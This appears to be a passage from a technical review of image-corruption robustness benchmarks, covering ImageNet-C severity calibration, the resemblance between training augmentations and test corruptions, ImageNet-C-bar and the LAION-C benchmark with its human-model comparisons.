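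Liu and colleagues' main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all perturbed versions of an image. Every embedding has length 1, so if an image has only two versions and their embeddings are 60 degrees apart, the distance between them is 1 and the radius is 0.5. A radius of 0 means that the perturbation has no effect on the embedding. Like flip probability, the radius can be computed without labels, and they found that it predicts average accuracy on the perturbed images fairly well with a straight-line fit.

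They judged the models generally not robust. For instance, frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, were consistently more robust than ResNets of similar size. These figures can't be compared with an mCE because the perturbation strengths differ.

### How strong is severity 1?

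Severity is only a rank within one corruption, so a developer who wants to know whether it resembles a real camera has to convert it into a physical quantity. For noise, a common choice is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the average squared change per pixel, MSE, with the largest possible pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

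in decibels. A lower value means more distortion, and a fall of 6 decibels doubles the typical change per pixel. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $c$ has an MSE of $c^2$ before clipping, so its PSNR is $-20\log_{10}c$. That is 21.9 decibels for $c=0.08$ and 8.4 for $c=0.38$.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer, a German research institute, measured what remains after clipping. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, they applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and compared each result with the original.

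| Severity | Standard deviation, 0 to 1 | Grey levels out of 255 | PSNR before clipping (dB) | PSNR measured (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

The measured values are higher because clipping removes part of the noise. The difference grows with severity, as more pixels reach black or white.

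Even severity 1 is heavy noise, at 20 grey levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not derive that figure from the measured noise of any camera or training set. The phone in Anaya and Barbu's collection had an average noise level of 19 in low light, measured at full size. Shrinking the picture to a sixth of its width would reduce independent noise to about 3 grey levels, so the full-size picture would need a noise level of about 120 to still have 20 after shrinking. Correlated noise shrinks less, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a developer with such a phone would learn little from the noise scores at severities 2 to 5.

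Shot noise has a more physical setting, the average number of photons that a white pixel collects, which is 60 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. With 3 photons, the standard deviation is 58% of the signal even in the brightest parts of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a range from negligible to destructive so that the benchmark would separate weak networks from strong ones. The high settings make sense for that purpose, but the average over all five severities does not predict how well a network will perform with any particular camera.

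The same severity level also corresponds to different corruption strengths in different versions of the benchmark. For 32 × 32 pixel images, such as those in CIFAR-10, YAMLE's settings for Gaussian noise run from 0.04 to 0.10. The strongest of these is weaker than severity 2 on full-size images, which is another reason not to compare CIFAR-10-C scores with ImageNet-C scores.

### Uneven and reversed steps

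PSNR treats all changes to pixels alike, so Becker and colleagues added two other measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. If $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are a window's average brightness in each image, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

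The first factor falls when the brightness changes, and the second falls when the contrast or the pattern changes. Identical images score 1. LPIPS, the third measure, runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean a greater visible difference.

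The steps between severities are uneven. With spatter, PSNR drops by 13.9 decibels between severities 1 and 2 but only 2.3 between 2 and 3. Across all five severities, PSNR varies by less than 4 decibels for JPEG compression and almost 12 for Gaussian noise.

Some corruptions get milder from one severity to the next, apparently because of the settings in the code. The clearest case is saturation, where severities 1 and 2 remove colour and 3 to 5 add it. Severity 3 only doubles the saturation and is the mildest of the five by LPIPS, at 0.083 compared with 0.187 for severity 2. Frosted-glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random. Severity 2 allows wider swaps than severity 1 but makes one pass over the image instead of two, and its PSNR is slightly better. The same happens between severities 3 and 4, where the passes fall from three to two. LPIPS, which estimates perceived difference, still rises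 at every step of this blur, so the severities are in the right order perceptually.

Elastic transformation has the largest reversal. At severities 1 and 2, the program also shifts and skews the whole picture, with random displacements of up to 10% and 20% of its width. From severity 3, the limit is 2%, and finer ripples cause most of the distortion. PSNR therefore rises from 12.8 to 18.7 decibels between severities 2 and 3. A plot of accuracy against severity for this corruption would mix two quite different distortions.

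None of the three measures can replace a test of the model. At every severity, the brightness corruption has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise, 9.4 against 10.6 decibels at severity 5. By that measure it is the worse distortion. Yet ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C is about 32% under changes of brightness and 71% under Gaussian noise. Adding the same amount to neighbouring pixels preserves the edges and textures that a classifier uses, and random noise buries them. Becker and colleagues likewise present their measurements as descriptions of distortion, without claiming that they predict difficulty. (The brightness corruption also only ever brightens. A developer worried about dark images has to test them separately.)

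### One name for two blurs

Researchers who study how people perceive image quality have their own distortions, some of which share names with those in ImageNet-C. Becker and colleagues compared two corruptions called Gaussian blur, one from the ImageNet-C code and one from ARNIQA, a method for rating image quality. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with LPIPS in brackets. A PSNR of 50 means the image did not measurably change.

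| Severity | ImageNet-C version | ARNIQA version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 (0.171) | 50.0 (0.000) |
| 2 | 24.3 (0.316) | 35.6 (0.026) |
| 3 | 22.9 (0.402) | 27.4 (0.161) |
| 4 | 21.9 (0.462) | 24.2 (0.300) |
| 5 | 20.8 (0.544) | 21.3 (0.491) |

Severity 3 in one version is about as strong as severity 1 in the other, so a paper that reports robustness to "Gaussian blur at severity 3" also needs to name the software. The table leaves out SSIM because the study's figures for the two versions appear to use different scales. At severity 5, the two versions have nearly the same PSNR and LPIPS, but one minus SSIM is 0.032 for the first and 0.393 for the second.

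Degradations that look similar can also have different causes. A wrongly focused lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing in the camera's processor all produce blur, but they need different remedies, and the blur varies across the frame in different ways. Becker and colleagues therefore classify each degradation by both cause and visible effect. The cause is the environment, the sensor and lens, the image processing, or a fault in transmission or the wider system. The effects include noise, blur, compression and occlusion. Combining the two gives twelve groups. Brightness, which Hendrycks and Dietterich class as weather, falls in a group for exposure and illumination. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each degradation one main cause is a convention, since real images often suffer from several at once.

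They then tested models on 59 degradations: 19 from ImageNet-C, 24 from ARNIQA and 16 that imitate camera or system faults. All of these tests concern object detection, so they do not show how a classifier would respond. Elastic transformation also complicates detection scores because it moves the objects but not the boxes that mark their correct positions, so a detector can lose points for finding an object in its new place.

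The main detector, YOLOv10, generally lost more accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions than on ARNIQA's at the same severity. Becker and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C being a stress test, whereas ARNIQA's distortions are meant to span visible differences in quality. Part of the gap may simply be because five of the 24 ARNIQA distortions, including impulse noise and colour shift, left the images practically unchanged, with a PSNR of 50 at all five severities. ARNIQA's JPEG compression, on the other hand, has a PSNR of 4.9 decibels at its mildest setting, far worse than the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Ordinary compression does not degrade images that much, so some of the ARNIQA distortions may not have run as intended.

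## Similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions

ImageNet-C forbids training on its fifteen simulated corruptions but allows training on images that look like them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), for example, describes AugMix and DeepAugment as "disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions". Even so, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether such methods improve results because their training images resemble the test corruptions. If so, the gains may disappear on other kinds of corruption.

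The first experiment tested networks on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images. Each network was trained with one simple type of augmentation, which overlaid several randomly altered copies of each training image. None of the networks saw motion blur in training, but those trained with geometric changes made clearly fewer errors on the blurred test images than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes brought no gain. Geometric changes probably helped because overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

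### Measuring the distance between two transforms

To go beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation and read the values in its last hidden layer, just before the output. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of these values for image $x$, the feature of a transform $t$ is the average change it makes to them:

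$$f(t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\big(\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $S$ is a fixed sample of 100 training images. Two transforms count as similar if their features are close together, even if they change individual pixels differently.

An augmentation scheme draws a new random transform for each training image, so it has many features, and a corruption also varies from image to image. The minimal sample distance (MSD) is the distance from the corruption's average feature $\bar f_c$ to the nearest transform in a large sample $A$ from the scheme:

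$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\bar f_c\big\|$$

To measure how similar an augmentation scheme is to a corruption, Mintun and colleagues averaged the features of 100 random versions of the corruption, then searched 100,000 of the scheme's transforms for the one whose features were nearest to that average. A more obvious measure would be the distance between the scheme's average feature and the corruption's.

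The two measures can disagree. Suppose the network has only two features and a corruption changes them by (3, 0) on average. Of 100 transforms sampled from a scheme, 99 have the feature (0, 4) and one has (3, 1). The scheme's average is (0.03, 3.97), so the distance between averages is

$$\sqrt{(3-0.03)^2+(0-3.97)^2}\approx4.96$$

while the MSD is the distance from (3, 1) to (3, 0), which is 1. The table adds two simpler schemes for comparison.

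| Features of the scheme's transforms | Distance between averages | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| Always (0, 4) | 5.00 | 5 |
| (0, 4) in 99 samples, (3, 1) in one | 4.96 | 1 |
| Always (3, 2) | 2.00 | 2 |

The rare transform barely changes the average but reduces the MSD from 5 to 1. Which measure is better depends on whether a network can learn from rare examples.

Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. If a share $p$ of the training images has impulse noise, with average feature $\mu_I$, and the rest have motion blur, with average feature $\mu_M$, the distance between averages is

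$$\big\|p\,\mu_I+(1-p)\,\mu_M-\mu_I\big\|=(1-p)\,\big\|\mu_M-\mu_I\big\|$$

The distance between averages grew linearly as the noisy images became rarer, reaching 95% of its maximum when their share was 5%. The error on impulse noise and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero. The distance between averages therefore fails as a predictor because it depends on how often the useful examples occur, whereas the network needs only a few of them. In the earlier experiment with salt-and-pepper noise, a small share of noisy training images was also enough.

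### 512 augmentation schemes

For the main test, Mintun and colleagues formed $2^9=512$ augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine simple transforms (five geometric and four of colour). They trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and compared the error on each corruption with the scheme's MSD to that corruption.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the schemes by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The table shows a selection of these results, along with results from a repeat using features from a different network, VGG-19.

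| Corruption | Correlation, original feature network | Correlation, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The prediction is good for noise and blur but only moderate for weather, since a correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ranks. It fails for brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single, simple property that already varies a lot between photographs, so the network's features may represent it poorly. With VGG-19 as the feature network, only 10 corruptions still have correlations above 0.6, although the corruptions with strong and weak correlations are mostly the same.

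A correlation over 512 schemes does not prove that resemblance causes the gains. A scheme with more transforms produces more varied samples, so its nearest sample tends to be closer to any corruption, and variety might help the network for some other reason. But individual transforms also brought samples closer to specific corruptions. Adding solarize, a colour change that can create bright pixels much as impulse noise does, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but had little effect on the distance to motion blur, while horizontal shifts showed the opposite pattern.

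Mintun and colleagues also varied the similarity directly. They drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on small fixed subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen transforms worked as well as the full AugMix scheme, which would produce about 5 million during training. About 100 of the nearest transforms were enough to beat full AugMix, though only by about 1%. Using the most distant transforms lowered accuracy by about 5%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the most distant transforms may also be unusual in other ways.

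All of these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels. For full-size photographs, the evidence comes from a new benchmark.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions unlike its original fifteen. To find such corruptions, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 filters and noise patterns from image-processing software, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to a person. They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each and kept only those on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of the same network's error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the heaviest distortions, which tend to differ most from those in ImageNet-C.

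Mintun and colleagues measured the distance from every corruption in a candidate set to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C. Here they compared averages, because neither set was a training scheme. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C. They include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. A companion set for small images, CIFAR-10-C-bar, shares five of the ten and adds others, such as ripples and circular motion blur. The researchers fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

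The next table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the error of a ResNet-50 with default augmentation, calculated from the reported error rates. That network's error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. AutoAugment applies combinations of geometric and colour changes that a search algorithm selected.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
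|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its gain on the new set. Patch noise and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was 4.2 points better there. This fits the resemblance explanation, because patch noise is close to little besides the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C and frosted-glass blur, whose swapped pixels resemble noise. The same happened on small images, where AugMix kept 70% of its gain and patch noise kept 33%.

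Five other networks, whose robustness came mainly from their design or from extra training data, scored between 3.4 points better and 1.1 points worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C, so the new set was not simply harder.

The repainted images do not look like any of the fifteen corruptions, yet two thirds of their gain disappeared on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mainly helps against distortions of fine detail, which are less common in that set. If so, gains can shrink even when the training images do not resemble the test corruptions.

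The averages also depend heavily on individual corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but gained at most 2.4 points on either of the two sparkle corruptions. All the methods reduced the error on blue noise. The measured distance between blue noise and impulse noise was large, but the two are conceptually similar, so the measure may be inaccurate here. Excluding blue noise and the checkerboard from the averages almost eliminates the gains of AutoAugment and patch noise, leaving errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network.

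### Training on one corruption and testing on another

A more direct test needs no feature network. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained one network on each corruption in ImageNet-C and tested it on all the others. They define robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Let $G_{a\to b}$ be the rise in robustness to corruption $b$ after training on corruption $a$. The overlap between the two is

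$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{G_{a\to b}}{G_{b\to b}}+\frac{G_{b\to a}}{G_{a\to a}}\right)\right\}$$

For example, if training on noise raises robustness to blur by 0.10 and training on blur raises it by 0.40, the first ratio is 0.25. If the second ratio is 0.50, the overlap is 0.375. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

Laugros and colleagues used full-size images from 100 ImageNet classes and found large overlaps among the noise corruptions and, more broadly, among corruptions that damage texture, including blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Two network designs gave very similar results. These overlaps support the claim that training on one distortion helps with related ones, but they conflict with the earlier finding that training on one type of blur did not help with others.

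They also found two simple corruptions that had no overlap with any of the fifteen. One covers the edges of the picture with a plain border, and the other covers part of the picture with a plain square. Three of four networks known for robustness on ImageNet-C did worse on these than a standard ResNet-50. DeepAugment, for instance, raised the corruption error from 53 to 60 for borders and from 63 to 72 for squares. AugMix was the exception, with errors of 50 and 63. Choosing a network by its mCE could therefore lead to more errors on a camera whose lens may be partly covered by dirt.

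A developer cannot reliably judge by eye whether training augmentations overlap with test corruptions. *VITA* (2022) cites an older experiment in which networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, although people could not tell the two apart.

If resemblance matters, a scheme that produces a wide range of distortions should protect against more corruptions. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) built such a scheme from random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes, leaving out added noise because of the benchmark's rule. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 55.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 52.6% for DeepAugment and 48.3% for AugMix. They take this as a hint that their transforms cover more corruptions. However, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) suggests that PRIME's images also match the benchmark's fifteen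 corruptions better, so the ImageNet-C score can't show whether the improvement comes from the range of distortions or from their resemblance to the test corruptions.

### Augmentations that resemble the new set

ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar are also fixed lists of corruptions, and some augmentations help more on them than on the original benchmarks. The next table gives accuracy gains on CIFAR-10, calculated from results that Siedel and colleagues published in December 2025. Random Erasing blanks out part of a training image, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another.

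| Change to the training images | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Random Erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Patched noise, added to Random Erasing | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Computer-generated photographs | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Random Erasing gained six times as much on the new set, where the checkerboard corruption also hides parts of the picture, while noise gained less there. We would expect both results if augmentations help more against corruptions that resemble them. However, Siedel and colleagues did not measure distances or report each corruption separately, and the figures are from the best of three runs. The gain from generated photographs, which contain no deliberate distortion, did not shrink on the new set either. On TinyImageNet, these photographs added about 9 points on both benchmarks, but Random Erasing added only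 1.1 points on the new set, compared with 1.7 on the other.

### Other explanations for the gains

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, explain robustness without reference to the test corruptions. They argue that an augmentation helps if it produces many images very close to the original, because training then leads to a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect its error. They use this flatness to derive a bound on the error under distribution shift.

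DeepAugment's results fit Yoo and Yoon's explanation that augmentation helps when it produces images close to the originals. On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment produced almost no close images, and error under corruption rose from 59.1% to 62.3%. On ImageNet it produced many, and error fell from 69.4% to 56.7%. But AugMix produced just as many on ImageNet and reduced error by only 0.03 points, so closeness cannot be the whole explanation. The results also don't rule out an effect of similarity between augmentations and test corruptions, which Yoo and Yoon did not measure.

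A better reason for caution is that a gain can be smaller on ImageNet-C-bar than on the original corruptions even when training uses no special augmentation. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (August 2026) stop updating a network's first layers early in training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this lowered the mCE of MobileNetV2, a small network, by 3.0 points on the original corruptions but by only 0.5 on the C-bar set. A smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that training augmentations resemble the original corruptions. The subset experiment and the overlap scores are more convincing because in both the researchers varied the training distortions directly.

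Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers who develop general methods split the corruptions into two dissimilar groups, one for tuning a method and one for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions do not serve this purpose well because they are too similar to the other fifteen. If a developer knows what the camera will produce, Mintun and colleagues instead suggest looking for simulated corruptions that are as similar as possible to the real ones, since robustness is most likely to carry over between similar corruptions.

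## LAION-C: distortions rare in web-scale training data

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's fifteen simulated corruptions was easy to follow while networks learned from ImageNet alone. Many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions of web images collected with little filtering. These images include blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, so a network can train on corruptions like those in the test without anyone adding them on purpose.

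Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *LAION-C*, they argued that a high ImageNet-C score therefore no longer shows whether a network generalises or has simply been trained on similar images. They then built a benchmark from distortions they expected to be rare in that collection.

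### How much of CLIP's robustness comes from exposure

Researchers can test the exposure explanation by removing the relevant images from the training set and retraining the model. Two studies did this with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and reached different conclusions. Both removed drawings and similar pictures rather than corrupted photographs.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compared images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical images. It tested CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. CLIP labeled 35% of the sketches correctly when the most similar training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training set contained a near-copy.

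They then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 201 million, that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches. The researchers concluded that close similarity explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

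However, the removal was narrow. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were removed from the training set, but sketches of cats stayed. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most thoroughly filtered set were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images and extracted 57 million natural images from LAION.

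When trained only on these natural images, CLIP labeled 17.8% of test renditions correctly, compared with 39.6% when trained on 57 million random LAION images. The model trained on natural images did slightly better on test photographs (39.7% against 37.0%), so it had not simply learned less. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%.

The results are compatible because CLIP needs experience with the style of the test image, but not a near-copy of it. If the same holds for corruptions, blurred photographs of cars and kitchens in LAION would help a network recognise a blurred toucan. Exposure to corrupted images in training remains a plausible explanation for high ImageNet-C scores, but neither study tested it directly by isolating blur, noise or compression.

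### Six distortions and sixteen classes

Each distortion in LAION-C has five strengths. The table gives the mildest and the strongest settings for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions, 8% of image width | 20 regions, 200% of image width |
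| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on 16 × 16 pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | 50 grey levels | 150 to 255 grey levels |

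The distortions interfere with different cues. For instance, Vertical Lines keeps the colours but destroys texture, while Mosaic and Stickers add misleading details, so a model has to rely on the overall shape.

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, bottle and tool, because people cannot choose quickly among hundreds of labels. They selected 273 validation photographs per broad class, excluding any that showed objects from two classes. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each photograph gives 131,040 test images. Random guessing is correct about 6% of the time. Mistaking a toucan for a pelican counts as correct because both are birds, so the score is weak evidence of fine-grained recognition.

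LAION-C sets its distortion strengths so that accuracy falls gradually from nearly perfect to chance. At the highest strength, either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, did no better than guessing. The evaluation covered 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large transformers trained on web images. Most of these models output probabilities for ImageNet's original classes, so the evaluation averaged the probabilities within each of LAION-C's broader classes and chose the class with the highest average.

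### Evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar

The search of LAION is better evidence that web-scale data contains the ImageNet-C corruptions than that the LAION-C distortions are rare there. Li and colleagues searched for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts, and they show matching pictures, which establishes that such pictures exist but not how common they are. They report no equivalent search for the LAION-C distortions. LAION probably contains some examples of these too, since photo mosaics and glitch effects are familiar styles in digital art and the code for Glitched follows a publicly available program.

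Li and colleagues also infer from LAION-C's difficulty that it is probably further from the training data than ImageNet-C. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the better models had all levelled off at high scores, while their LAION-C scores were lower and varied widely. But a distortion can also be hard because it removes information. A plain black square is impossible to classify, however many black squares the training set contains. Even at level 1, Geometric Shapes hides 62% of the object and Stickers hides 66%, and at level 5 both hide more than 90%. Li and colleagues also set the top level where people or ViT-B scored at chance, which partly guaranteed low scores.

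The remaining evidence is the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of images through a network's features. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of the two collections and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ their covariance matrices. The distance is

$$F=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to

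$$F=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

so the distance grows when the collections differ in their average or in their spread. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, Li and colleagues measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

Rare images barely change this measure. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 across the training images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 across the distorted images. The distance is $9+1=10$. If 1% of the training images had the same distortion, the distance would still be 9.85. In LAION-400M, that 1% would be four million images, which could be enough for a model to learn from. Mintun and colleagues designed their minimal sample distance to avoid this problem, and a similar search for the nearest LAION images would be a better test.

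The figures also lack a baseline, the distance between LAION and undistorted ImageNet photographs. That distance may be large, because *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) rebuilt ImageNet by searching LAION's captions and found that the result looked distinctly unlike the original. Part of both the 40 and the 70 may come from the photographs themselves rather than the distortions. The gap between the two figures suggests that LAION-C changes images more, but stronger versions of familiar corruptions might also increase the distance.

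### Fine-tuning on the distortions

To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. The model was originally trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection of web images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted images stayed above 99%.

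The gains vary with distortion strength. At level 5, accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images contain far more usable information than the model could originally extract. On Stickers at level 5, accuracy rose only from 8.1% to 14.3%, so a low score there may mean that almost nothing is left to recognise.

The starting score of 24.6% for Stickers is also doubtful, because the accuracies that Li and colleagues list for the same model at each strength average about 45% before fine-tuning. For Geometric Shapes, the listed accuracies average about 12%, but the starting score is given as 64.4%. The size of the gain on these two distortions is therefore uncertain.

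Large gains from fine-tuning also suggest that the model had not mastered the distortions during its web training, which indirectly supports the claim that they are unfamiliar to it. Comparing the two benchmarks on this point would require fine-tuning the same model on the ImageNet-C corruptions too.

### People and models on the same images

Nineteen students each labeled 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions first, and earned a small bonus for every block of images in which they got more than 90% correct. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so only about six students saw each distortion.

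The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models Li and colleagues report results for, including the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 65.1 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
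| Vertical Lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. They compare the best of many models with the best of only about six people, and each person's score comes from just 300 images, which leaves a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. The small differences on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines could easily be due to chance, but the leads of 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions are too large to be explained that way.

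The strongest single model, a large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions. People averaged 47.0%. Taking the best human score on each distortion gives an average of 55.2%, but this combines scores from different people because nobody saw all six.

EVA's lead on covered images may come from its training, in which it learned to predict hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with Stickers and Geometric Shapes. If they are right, those two distortions resemble EVA's training task, even if no such pictures exist on the web. The evidence is mixed. BEiT v2, another model trained with hidden patches, did fairly well on Stickers (43.8%) but scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, worse than ResNet-50.

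Models can also achieve high accuracy by using the background. Some transformers still labeled images correctly when stickers hid nearly all of the object, probably by relying on what remained of the scene. Water at the edge of a picture, for example, suggests a boat. GPT-4o's mistakes often came from describing the pasted pieces and ignoring the picture underneath. It labeled a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly because it took many of the small tiles for butterflies.

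### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measures how often they succeed and fail together, beyond what chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and agree on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the images, with both right or both wrong, then

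$$p_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two observers with 75% accuracy would agree on 62.5% of images by chance. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is $0.175/0.375$, or about 0.47. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Their wrong labels do not have to match.

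Li and colleagues report values of 0 to 0.4 between people and models in the text, and 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They take these low values as a sign that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

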